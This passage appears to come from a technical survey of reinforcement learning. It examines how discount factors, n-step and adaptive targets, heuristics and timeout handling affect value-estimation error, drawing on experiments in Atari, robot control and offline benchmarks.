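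Overestimates and underestimates have different effects. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, some action satisfies $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\ge h(s)$, which means that planning one step ahead never lowers the heuristic's estimate. The exact value function of any policy meets this condition. The bias from an improvable heuristic is at most $(1-\lambda)\gamma$ times its discounted underestimation along the optimal policy's path, so even large underestimates in states that the optimal policy never visits do not increase this bound.

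In one example, a chain of ten states, the best policy moves right, through a penalty, while a small reward on the left attracts a short-sighted agent. With the value function of a random policy as the heuristic, the agent finds the optimal policy at $\lambda=0.5$. It fails to do so at the same $\lambda$ when the heuristic is the short-sighted policy's value function, even though that policy earns more than the random one from the starting state. Both heuristics are improvable. The random policy sometimes reaches the rewards on the right by chance, so its values increase toward the right.

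Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots with 30 random seeds per task, raising $\lambda$ during training. They fitted the heuristic to returns from earlier policies, except in a sparse-reward reaching task, where they used the distance to the goal. The method learned much faster in most tasks, but the gain was minor for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and the method may have settled on a worse solution for a swimming robot. Lowering the discount factor with a zero heuristic gave no improvement over the same algorithm with an imitation warm start. On a hopping robot, a constant $\lambda$ of about 0.95 worked best, and performance fell above 0.98. Since a larger $\lambda$ reduces the bias, Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit to the shorter horizon combined with the heuristic's guidance.

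A practitioner can use recorded transitions to test whether a heuristic is improvable, at least where the data contain several samples of the same action from similar states. The heuristic's accuracy along the optimal path is harder to check, because finding that path is the purpose of training. Raising $\lambda$ toward 1 avoids relying permanently on an untested heuristic, but the agent must eventually learn over the full horizon.

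## Experiments on small problems with known answers

Researchers can compare learned values with the true ones when a problem is small enough to solve exactly, which lets them trace an error to its source. In larger tasks they usually see only the final score, which reflects the combined effects of bootstrapping error, off-policy bias and leaving out rewards beyond the horizon.

### The combination lock

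Park and colleagues designed a task called combination-lock to measure bootstrapping error. The agent moves along a line of states and chooses between two actions in each. The correct action takes it one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, with no discounting, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps that remain. In the longest version, with 4,096 states, the start has a value of −4,095. The correct actions are random but fixed, so the network has to memorise them.

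One experiment compared DQN with one-step targets to DQN with 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. DQN is the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. The one-step learner trained on single moves, drawn evenly from all states and both actions. The 64-step learner trained on segments that began in a random state and contained either 64 correct moves or 64 wrong ones, with equal probability.

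Using separate datasets was fairer than using a shared one. A dataset of single moves contains no 64-step segments for the 64-step learner to train on. In the segment data, a wrong move returns the agent to the start, where it repeats the mistake for the other 63 moves, so about 49% of recorded moves are the same mistake in the same state. Park and colleagues confirmed that the one-step learner did worse on the segment data.

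As the lock grew longer, the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN. The two learners had similar errors against their own training targets, but the one-step learner's errors against the true values were much larger and grew with distance from the goal.

Small errors with the same sign would produce this pattern. Suppose every estimate is 0.1 higher than its target. With one-step targets, the start is 4,095 updates away from the goal, so its value is about 410 too high. With 64-step targets, it is only 64 updates away, so its value is 6.4 too high. The training loss would be equally low in both cases, so a low training loss is little evidence that the values are accurate.

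The one-step learner improved little or not at all with larger networks, lower learning rates or slower updates of the target network, the delayed copy of the value network that supplies the bootstrapped values. The 64-step learner did much better with the default network. Park and colleagues concede that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still solve the task, but argue that needing so much computation is itself a failure to scale.

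The experiment leaves out most off-policy bias. Every segment that starts with a correct action continues with correct actions, so the 64-step target for that action has the true value as its fixed point. Park and colleagues write that the optimal action values are the same for both learners, but this is true only of correct actions. A wrong move followed by optimal play is worth −1 plus the value of the start, while a segment of 64 wrong moves gives −64 plus the value of the start.

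Both fixed points still lead to the same policy, but the bias makes the 64-step learner's task easier. At the start, the true value of the correct action is only 1 higher than that of the other action, and both values are around −4,095. In the 64-step data, the gap is 64. The wider gap leaves more room for error when the agent picks an action, and probably reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of two noisy values. Segments with one wrong move followed by 63 correct ones would have removed the difference.

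This weakens the comparison of success rates more than the comparison of value errors, because Park and colleagues measured value errors against the number of steps remaining, which is the value of the correct action. The success rate is also a strict measure. The agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, so one wrong choice anywhere on the lock traps it in a loop forever.

Bootstrapping error is still the most plausible explanation for why errors grow with distance. The networks had three layers of 512 units, which is small by current standards. The result shows that networks this small can accumulate large errors even with full data coverage and a deterministic environment. It doesn't show how much a large network would gain from 64-step targets on ordinary data, where good and bad actions occur in the same segment.

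### A lower discount factor as protection against error

In the longest version of the combination lock, lowering the discount factor to $\gamma'=0.99$ would make the correct first action better than the wrong one by only $0.99^{4095}$, or about $10^{-18}$, a difference no ordinary network could learn. In other problems, however, using a discount factor lower than the task's true one produces a better policy than using the true one.

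Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found that a lower discount factor greatly improved play in Tetris. The natural discount factor there is 1, because a cleared line counts the same whenever it happens. Their learner estimated values from a standard set of board features. It cleared about 4,000 lines per game with a factor of 1, and slightly more than 20,000 with a factor between 0.84 and 0.88. Those lower factors give a discount horizon of only six to eight pieces, although the score counted every line in the game.

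They explain this by splitting the loss into two parts. If the task has discount factor $\gamma$, the learner uses $\gamma'$ and no reward exceeds $R_{max}$, the loss is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{\gamma-\gamma'}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}R_{max}}_{\text{discount error}}+\underbrace{\frac{2\gamma'\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma')^3}R_{max}}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the learner fits its targets in a single round, relative to the largest possible value. The discount error is the price of undervaluing distant rewards, and it disappears at $\gamma'=\gamma$. The approximation error grows steeply as $\gamma'$ approaches 1, because errors then persist through many rounds of bootstrapping. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is smallest at a $\gamma'$ of about 0.77.

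Petrik and Scherrer do not accept this as a full explanation, because the second term can greatly exaggerate the real error. In any fixed problem, the approximation error grows no faster than $1/(1-\gamma')$, the same rate as the discount error. They suggest that a lower discount factor helps in Tetris because rewards are sparse, so lowering it removes more error than reward. A player clears a line only once every 2.5 pieces on average, whereas errors in the value estimates arise at every step.

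Even this argument explains the result only if the estimates are poor. In the example with $\gamma=0.99$, it predicts an improvement when $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.4, and a learner that gave every state the same value could achieve $\varepsilon=0.5$. Tetris is also too large to solve exactly, so the experiment shows that a shorter horizon helped but cannot confirm why.

### Overfitting to a small dataset

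Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study errors that come only from limited data, without function approximation. Their learner estimates transition probabilities from recorded experience, then finds the exact best policy for the estimated model. Planning further ahead gives the learner more opportunities to exploit chance patterns in the data.

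Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives nothing immediately but has a 10% chance of leading to a reward of 8 on the next step. The risky action's expected reward is 0.8, so the safe one is better. A learner that has tried the risky action only twice has a 19% chance of having seen at least one success. If it has, it estimates the chance of success at 50% or 100%, and without discounting it wrongly chooses the risky action. With $\gamma'=0.2$, one success in two tries gives the risky action an estimated value of only 0.8, so the learner makes this mistake only if both tries succeed, which happens 1% of the time.

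But if the true chance of success were 50%, the risky action would be worth 4, and a learner with the low discount factor would wrongly play safe in 75% of datasets, compared with 25% without discounting.

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound that contains both effects. Suppose that the learner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{max}$, and has $n$ samples of each of the $|A|$ actions in each of the $|S|$ states. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss is at most

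$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma'}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}R_{max}+\frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma')^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma'}|}{\delta}}$$

The first term is the same discount error as before. The second is the estimation error, which grows with $\gamma'$ and shrinks with more data. $\Pi_{\gamma'}$ is the set of policies that, given the rewards, could be optimal under some transition probabilities. At $\gamma'=0$ it usually contains only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions can't change the learner's choice of policy. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising $\gamma'$ never removes a policy from the set, and that in almost every problem the set eventually includes nearly all policies. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the set seems to grow gradually, which makes the discount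 factor useful for controlling overfitting.

They tested the prediction on 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states, two actions and $\gamma=0.99$. For each problem they generated many datasets of 5 to 50 trajectories, each 10 steps long, and calculated the exact loss of the learned policy in the true problem. The loss was U-shaped in $\gamma'$. On average the best $\gamma'$ rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65. The best $\gamma'$ correlated positively with dataset size in almost all of the individual problems.

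In a related test, Jiang and colleagues found the usual sign of overfitting. As $\gamma'$ increased, the learned policy kept improving in the estimated model, but beyond some point it got worse in the real problem.

The bound predicts the direction of these effects but is too loose for choosing a discount factor. Even for the largest datasets, which had about 25 samples per state and action, the bound with rewards up to 1 and $\delta=0.05$ is lowest at $\gamma'=0$, where it allows a loss of 99.7 out of a maximum return of 100. Cross-validation worked much better. For each candidate $\gamma'$, Jiang and colleagues learned a policy from part of the data and evaluated it at the full $\gamma$ in a model estimated from the rest. The loss was close to that of the best fixed discount factor at every dataset size, although the method gives biased estimates when data are scarce.

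A sharp cut can have the same benefit. Jiang and colleagues also tested a tree-search planner in RockSample, a simulated task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. The planner had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of trajectories before each move. An intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, while the tested depths went up to about 20.

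The random problems probably make short horizons look safer than they are. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, chosen at random, so two actions usually share some possible next states and the effect of a choice fades quickly. Delayed penalties and permanent flags are rare in such problems. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

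### From exact planning to temporal-difference learning

Deep reinforcement learning often has no explicit model to overfit, but a lower discount factor can still act as a regulariser, a modification that discourages a learner from fitting noise. Amit and colleagues prove that for several temporal-difference methods, it is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term to the training loss. The prediction error for one step shows the basic effect:

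$$r_t+\gamma' V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=\big[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]-(\gamma-\gamma')V(s_{t+1})$$

The term in brackets is the ordinary error, and the last term lowers the estimate for $s_t$ in proportion to the estimated value of the next state. When values are positive, this pulls the estimates toward zero, much as standard regularisation does to a network's weights. In experiments with tabular methods and function approximation, Amit and colleagues found that the benefit depended strongly on the amount of data, how evenly the data covered the problem, and how quickly the starting state stopped affecting the process.

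In offline learning, the same bias may protect against another error. If an action is rare in the data, the network may greatly overestimate its value, and there are no new data to correct the mistake. A smaller $\gamma'$ gives such estimates less weight. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse*, mention earlier work on this "pessimistic effect" of a low discount factor in offline data.

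These results support a low discount factor when data are scarce or estimates are poor, but they give little guidance on how low it should be for a large network. Jiang and colleagues' bound uses a count of possible policies that does not reflect the network's architecture or training, both of which affect overfitting. The advantage of a low discount factor should also shrink as the dataset grows, because the estimation error falls while the discount error stays the same. On-policy $n$-step targets avoid this lasting error.

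### How far ahead an agent must look if random play values the tail

The experiments so far use artificial problems or games whose true values are unknown. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated exact answers for 155 deterministic versions of common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen suite of video games and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They built the dataset, called BRIDGE, with a program that listed every reachable state, up to tens of millions per game, and the result of every action.

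The first experiment tested values that assume the agent will act completely at random after its next action. These values are usually far too low, but in 104 of the 155 games, always choosing the action with the highest value is optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 games, and in only 15 of the other 51.

Random play can be a good substitute for the tail of the return because the value estimates only have to rank the actions correctly. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, an agent earns 1 for each correct action until its first mistake, but receives the total only at the end. With two actions and 50 steps, a correct first action is worth 50 under perfect play and about 2 under random play. A wrong first action is worth 0 under both, so random play still ranks the correct action first even though it undervalues that action by about 48. A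 truncated return with no estimate of the tail would be 0 for both actions unless it covered the entire episode.

Random play is less useful when only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. With two actions and 50 steps, the correct first action still has the higher value, but the agent would need around $2^{49}$ random episodes to notice. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure, the effective horizon, therefore includes the number of episodes required. (It is unrelated to the effective horizon based on discounting.)

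The definition uses a simple algorithm called GORP. At each step, GORP tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ episodes of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. If the game has $A$ actions and $m_k$ is the smallest number of episodes that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

$$H=\min_k\,(k+\log_A m_k)$$

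In a game of $T$ steps with $A$ actions, GORP needs $T^2A^H$ steps of experience. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions in this version, $H$ is at most 10.2, so GORP needs at most about 180 million steps, compared with roughly $10^{25}$ in the worst case for a 50-step game. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested how well several theoretical estimates predicted how much experience PPO needs. One of them, the effective planning window, is the number of steps an agent must consider if it ignores all later rewards. Comparing it with the effective horizon therefore shows how much the substitute for those later rewards matters.

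| Estimate of PPO's training time | Treatment of the tail | Rank correlation | Median factor of error | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Searches the whole episode | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Effective planning window | Ignored | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | Valued by random play | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's measured training time | Not applicable | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

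The effective horizon ranked the games by difficulty about as well as DQN's training time did. It also predicted DQN's training time better than the planning window did, but the two were almost equally accurate in predicting DQN's success (86% against 85%). On 77 versions of the mazes with shaped rewards, the effective horizon predicted the change in PPO's training time better than the planning window did (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20), but it predicted the change in DQN's training time less well (0.35 against 0.70).

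These are correlations, so they do not prove that PPO or DQN succeeds by the same mechanism as GORP. The measure also does not account for generalisation, a network's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. GORP does not need generalisation in a deterministic game, because memorising one good sequence of actions is enough.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding randomness and neural networks. At each step, the game repeats the previous action with 25% probability, so a memorised sequence of actions no longer works. In more than half of the 155 games, an agent that chose each action by its expected return if all later actions were random still earned at least 95% of the optimal return.

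Their algorithm, SQIRL, trains a network to predict the full returns of random play, then improves the predictions with at most four rounds of bootstrapping. This avoids the long chains of updates that caused errors in the combination lock. SQIRL solved 69 games, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the games that both failed to solve. However, the researchers tuned SQIRL's lookahead and number of episodes separately for each game, and present it as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning rather than a practical competitor.

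The result shows that neural networks can often learn good policies with very little bootstrapping if random play ranks the actions correctly. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because the BRIDGE games last between 10 and 200 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable, so an action that does harm only after the cutoff counts as harmless even in the "true" values. In full-length Atari games, where exact values are unavailable, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three of six games and lower than both in two.

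## Ablations in online deep reinforcement learning

An ablation changes or removes one component of a system and leaves the rest alone. When an agent collects its own data, however, changing the value target also changes the training data, because a different target produces a different policy, which visits different states. Online ablations can therefore show that a longer or shorter target improved an agent, but often not why. Most of them use Atari games or simulated robots.

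### Three-step targets and replay memory

The original DQN agent used one-step targets. In 2018 Hessel and colleagues combined DQN with several later improvements in an agent called Rainbow, which used uncorrected three-step targets. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that removing the multi-step targets from Rainbow caused a large drop in performance in two separate studies.

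DQN and Rainbow both learn from a replay memory, which usually holds the one million most recent transitions. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) enlarged it to ten million. Rainbow's median score improved by 28.7%, while DQN's improved by 0.1%. Their version of Rainbow differed from DQN in four components, so they tested adding each one separately to DQN and removing each from Rainbow on 20 games. Three-step targets were the only component whose addition let DQN benefit from the larger memory, and the only one whose removal stopped Rainbow from benefiting.

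This was unexpected because a larger memory holds older data. The actions in it come from policies that differ more from the current one, which should make the off-policy bias of an uncorrected target worse. (The experiment measured how much each agent gained from a larger memory, and not which agent scored highest.)

### Why the larger memory helped

One possible explanation is that an $n$-step target multiplies the bootstrapped value by $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$, so errors in that value carry less weight and training stays stable on old data. Fedus and colleagues tested this by training one-step DQN with a discount factor of $\gamma^n$, but the larger memory still did not help.

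At $\gamma=0.99$ and $n=3$, that control's one-step target multiplies the bootstrapped estimate by 0.97, as the three-step target does. But with the one-step target a reward still moves back only one state per update, and the discount horizon falls from 100 steps to 34. The result is evidence against the smaller multiplier being a sufficient explanation, but it gives little evidence about faster reward propagation or the shorter chain of bootstrapped estimates, which no control in the study isolates. Faster propagation would help at any memory size, so it does not by itself explain why a larger memory matters.

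Noise may also explain the benefit of a larger memory. Longer targets vary more, and the more diverse data in a larger memory could keep a noisy learner from following every change in its recent experience. If so, the benefit should shrink in a more predictable game. Fedus and colleagues switched off "sticky actions", a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action, and compared targets of one, three, five and seven steps. The gains from a larger memory shrank, more so for longer targets, but did not disappear, so Fedus and colleagues regard noise as a partial explanation.

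The off-policy bias is the sum of the advantages of the recorded actions after the first, and a three-step target contains only two of those. In games where a single action rarely decides much, both advantages are probably close to zero, which would explain why the bias did so little damage. DQN with multi-step targets also gained from the larger memory when the researchers held the age of the oldest data fixed, so the benefit does not depend on old data. In the most extreme test, they trained agents entirely on another DQN agent's recorded play, using 200 million frames per game. Targets longer than one step still did better, and three steps worked well.

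Older data did hurt Rainbow in a separate comparison. With a memory of one million transitions, raising the age of the oldest policy from 250,000 to 2.5 million updates lowered the median score by 56.8%. But all agents made the same number of updates, so the agent with the older data also collected only a tenth as much new experience. Every agent also used three-step targets, so the comparison doesn't show whether older data would have hurt a one-step learner as much.

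### Changing the horizon during training

If long targets are useful while the value estimates are poor, and short ones are less biased once the estimates are good, the best $n$ should fall during training. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore built an agent, BBF, that lowers $n$ during training. They tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games.

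BBF periodically resets part of its network to random values, which keeps it from overfitting to early experience but also damages its value estimates. After each reset, $n$ starts at 10 and falls to 3 over the next 10,000 updates, then stays at 3 for the remaining 30,000 before the next reset. This schedule performed much better than a fixed $n$ of either 3 or 10. Schwarzer and colleagues based it on Kearns and Singh (2000), who showed theoretically that a larger $n$ converges faster but to a less accurate value function.

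Over the same period, BBF raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, so its discount horizon grows from 33 steps to 333 while its targets get shorter. The two changes are compatible because $\gamma$ sets how much distant rewards count and $n$ sets how much of the target comes from the value estimate. That estimate has a weight of 0.74 just after a reset, when the target spans ten steps, and 0.99 by the end of the schedule. Schwarzer and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ also worked better than keeping it fixed.

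Older evidence for raising the discount factor during training comes from *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which tested a DQN agent whose discount horizon grew by about 2% every 250,000 steps. This agent learned faster than one with a constant $\gamma$ of 0.99 in four of five Atari games, and about equally fast in the fifth.

Murphy ranks the shrinking $n$ fourth among BBF's components by contribution to performance, behind a larger network, more updates per observation and the periodic resets. The rising discount factor ranks seventh.

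### Averages of short and long targets

A learner can also average targets of several lengths. Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an $n$-step target with weighted averages that have the same contraction rate as that target. They prove that the average has lower variance if all one-step prediction errors have the same variance and every pair is equally, but not perfectly, correlated.

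For example, at $\gamma=0.99$ a mixture of 59.4% one-step target and 40.6% six-step target has the same contraction rate as a three-step target. If the prediction errors are uncorrelated, the mixture's variance is about 40% lower. The two also have the same off-policy bias if the recorded actions after the first are all equally bad on average. Switching between them therefore changes little besides the noise.

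Daley and colleagues trained DQN with $n$-step and mixture targets on five MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games on a 10×10 grid. The mixture did significantly better in one game when they matched it to a three-step target, and in three games when they matched it to a five-step target. The other differences were not significant. They also trained PPO on three simulated robots, with $\lambda$-returns matched to targets of 5, 10 and 20 steps. PPO learned significantly faster with the $\lambda$-returns in seven of the nine comparisons. Because PPO learns from its own recent data, off-policy bias has little effect on it.

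Daley and colleagues caution that lower variance may not be the only cause. A mixture also includes rewards from further ahead than the target it replaces, and a neural network trained on it may converge to different values.

### Longer targets in continuous control

Uncorrected multi-step targets have worked less well with simulated robots than with Atari games. *MINT* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared one-step and ten-step targets in soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. Each version was run five times on 11 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, for 500,000 steps. The table gives the average final returns, out of a possible 1,000. The last column shows the paper's own method, also called MINT, which chooses a target length for each training example.

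| Task | One-step | Ten-step | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up, sparse reward | 431 | 291 | 493 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 249 | 560 | 284 |
| Finger turn, easy | 492 | 498 | 663 |
| Finger turn, hard | 323 | 288 | 541 |
| Hopper stand | 345 | 25 | 374 |
| Hopper hop | 65 | 2 | 105 |
| Walker walk | 864 | 636 | 920 |
| Walker run | 554 | 273 | 635 |
| Cheetah run | 711 | 476 | 626 |
| Acrobot swing-up | 4 | 48 | 50 |
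| Fish swim | 183 | 232 | 195 |

The ten-step target did worse than the one-step target on seven of the eleven tasks, and it prevented almost all learning with the hopper. In a separate comparison on five robots, uncorrected five-step targets and Peng's $Q(\lambda)$ also often did worse than one-step SAC.

Off-policy bias is a likely reason. A ten-step target includes nine later actions chosen by older policies, compared with two in Rainbow's three-step target, and a hopping robot can fall after a single bad action. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and it has no three-step condition for a fair comparison with Atari.

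### MINT and the choice of an adaptive cut

MINT determines where to end each target by comparing the current policy with the one that collected the data. The target always includes the first prediction error in a recorded segment. At each later action, MINT looks up the old policy's probability of choosing that action and calculates the current policy's. If the current policy is at least as likely to choose it, the target stops there. If the current policy is 40% as likely, the target continues with a probability of 60%. A target can't exceed a fixed length, which was ten steps in the experiments above.

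The rule thus extends the target further ahead where the two policies disagree, whereas Retrace gives less weight to later steps there. Like Retrace, MINT adds up prediction errors, so the correct values remain a fixed point, though repeated updates are not guaranteed to reach it. Han and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the rule converges if the policies are similar enough or the segments short enough. At $\gamma=0.99$, if the policies' action probabilities differ by 0.1 in total variation distance, their condition requires an average length below about 1.05 steps, barely longer than a one-step target.

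MINT's average return was higher than one-step SAC's on ten of the eleven control tasks and higher than ten-step SAC's on nine. MINT differs from ten-step SAC in more than the truncation, since it also uses prediction errors and gives later ones less weight.

To test whether the adaptive choice itself improves the targets, Han and colleagues shuffled the chosen lengths among the segments, which keeps the mix of lengths but breaks their link to the data. The shuffled targets were noisier in 11 of 12 conditions, but they were closer to the reference values in six, further in two, and not clearly different in four. Nobody trained an agent with shuffled lengths, so the higher returns may have come from the mix of lengths or from the use of prediction errors.

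The results on Atari 100k were uneven. Han and colleagues added MINT to an existing agent, DrQ(ε), and compared the resulting scores with published scores for DrQ(ε) alone. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester, the mean over 26 games rose from 0.465 to 0.512, but the median fell from 0.313 to 0.152. Scores rose in 12 games and fell in 14. The table uses an older classification of the games by exploration difficulty.

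| Type of game | Higher with MINT | Lower with MINT |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to explore, best play near human level | Demon Attack +1.20, Boxing +0.87, Assault +0.51, Crazy Climber +0.50, Breakout +0.04, Chopper Command +0.04, Asterix +0.01 | James Bond −0.29, Pong −0.17, Battle Zone −0.16, Gopher −0.06 |
| Easy to explore, score can be exploited | Up'n Down +0.03, Seaquest +0.01 | Road Runner −0.35, Krull −0.25, Kangaroo −0.17, Kung Fu Master −0.07 |
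| Hard to explore, frequent rewards | Ms. Pac-Man +0.01 | Bank Heist −0.29, Frostbite −0.12, Qbert −0.07, Hero −0.02, Alien −0.02, Amidar −0.002 |
| Hard to explore, rare rewards | Freeway +0.06, Private Eye +0.0004 | None |

The four largest gains account for the rise in the mean, since the other 22 games together lowered it. The comparison is also a poor test of the horizon's effect. The original form of MINT learned badly in several games, so the Atari version uses a different target without the fixed-point guarantee, clips extreme targets and updates the delayed network on a different schedule. The comparison also uses only five runs per game for MINT, against published averages of 100 runs.

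Han and colleagues warn that MINT's average length does not predict whether it improves performance on a game. Performance improved on Assault and Demon Attack, with average lengths of 3.7 and 3.9 steps, but worsened on Pong and Qbert, with 4.3, and on Bank Heist, with 6.3. The length reflects how much the current and old policies differ, which need not match the best horizon for a target.

An experiment by Han and colleagues on a walking robot shows the problem more clearly than their Atari scores do. Raising the cap from 5 steps to 50 increased the average target length only from 3.9 to 4.8, which they present as a sign that the rule determines the horizon, not the cap. But the average return after 200,000 steps was 25 with the lower cap and 603 with the higher one. Under the higher cap, a minority of targets were much longer than the average, and these may have been important for learning.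 The experiment cannot confirm this, because it had only three runs per noise setting and the policies differed between the two caps.

### Timeouts treated as true endings

Training code that treats a timeout as the real end of a task counts all later rewards as zero, which does more harm as episodes get shorter.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely, so that at $\gamma=0.99$ every state has a value of 100. Its observations don't include the elapsed time, and timeouts are equally likely in every state. With episodes of $T$ steps, one target in $T$ lacks its bootstrapped value, which on average has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to $\gamma(1-1/T)$. The learned value is then about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps and 34 for episodes of 50. In a real task, timeouts occur more often in some states than in others, so the error can also change which action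 has the highest estimated value.

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on two simulated robots, a hopper and a two-legged walker, in episodes of 300 steps, then tested them for up to a million steps. Bootstrapping at timeouts gave much better results than treating timeouts as endings. With bootstrapping, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The advantage was also large in a task with no natural end, in which the agent pushed a cube to one target after another. Training episodes there lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000.

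Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the test with TD3, an off-policy relative of SAC, and a different physics simulator. Bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit again improved performance, most of all for the four-legged robot Ant and the running robot HalfCheetah. Reda and colleagues attribute this to how often these robots reach the limit. HalfCheetah's episodes end only at the limit, whereas a hopper's episode ends early if it falls. As an agent improves and falls less often, it reaches the limit more often, so the error tends to grow.

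Timeouts also affect conclusions about replay memory. Zhang and Sutton had found that large memories can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small grid world with a 200-step limit, then made the learner bootstrap at timeouts. Learning became much faster, and the size of the memory hardly mattered. Without bootstrapping, old records of timeouts become misleading as the agent improves, because its timeouts move to different states. Failing to bootstrap at timeouts is unlikely to explain why DQN did not profit from a larger memory in Atari, where Pardo and colleagues note that agents rarely reach the five-minute limit.

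Always bootstrapping at the time limit would be a mistake in tasks that actually end there. When Pardo and colleagues gave PPO the remaining time as an input and scored the hopper over exactly 300 steps, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance when falling no longer mattered. Without that input, training often became unstable when rewards were not discounted.

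### Tasks that lose from short targets

A low discount factor hurts performance most when actions have long-delayed effects and the value estimates are accurate enough to capture them. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner and colleagues resumed training from an already skilled agent with several discount factors. Play improved with longer discount horizons, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes of game time. At about 7.5 decisions per second, this is roughly 2,700 to 5,400 steps, compared with 100 steps at the common setting of $\gamma=0.99$. The agent already played well and had enormous amounts of training data, so the result doesn't contradict the benefit of starting BBF with a low discount factor.

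The pattern is less clear for targets that bootstrap. In the control tasks, ten-step SAC beat one-step SAC most clearly at swinging up a pendulum and an acrobot (a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint). Both usually have to swing back and forth several times to reach the top, so the first useful movements come well before the result. One-step SAC did better on the hopper, walker and cheetah.

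Even the kind of robot doesn't reliably predict how much the cap matters. In a longer version of the walking experiment, in which SAC adjusted its own randomness, MINT's return was 965 with a cap of 50 steps, 894 with a cap of 10 and 358 with a cap of 5. On a hopper with different training settings, caps between 3 and 20 made little difference.

The rarity of rewards does not by itself determine the best target length either. Random actions were least likely to earn any reward in the pendulum and sparse cartpole tasks, but the agent did better with ten-step targets on the pendulum and one-step targets on the cartpole, although returns varied widely between runs. Longer targets can propagate a reward to earlier states faster, but only after the agent has found one. MINT used longer targets in Private Eye than in any other Atari game, averaging 7.3 steps, and still scored about as well as random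 play.

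## Data-scaling studies in offline reinforcement learning

In offline experiments, every learner trains on the same fixed dataset, so, unlike in the online ablations, changing the target does not change the data. Researchers can also enlarge the dataset to see whether performance keeps improving. If a shortage of data were the only obstacle, one-step targets should eventually succeed, because their fixed point is correct. Park and colleagues tested this with up to a billion transitions per task. One-step learners stopped improving, while learners with longer targets often did much better.

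### Four tasks and a billion transitions

The four tasks come from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots that receive a goal along with the state and must reach it. In one task, a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm solves a version of the puzzle Lights Out on a grid of 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button flips it and its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a large maze. Only reaching the goal changes the reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.999, so the discount horizon is 1,000 steps.

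Scripts generated the data without access to the test goals, by moving random cubes to random places, pressing buttons in arbitrary order, or walking to random points in the maze. The learner chooses a goal for these recordings afterwards, often a state that the robot reached later in the same recording, and computes the rewards for that goal. Park and colleagues compared datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions, while most offline research uses 1 to 5 million.

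They began with four standard methods:

- Flow behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions and learns no values. Its policy is a flow model, a network that turns random noise into an action in several small steps and can represent several distinct ways of acting.
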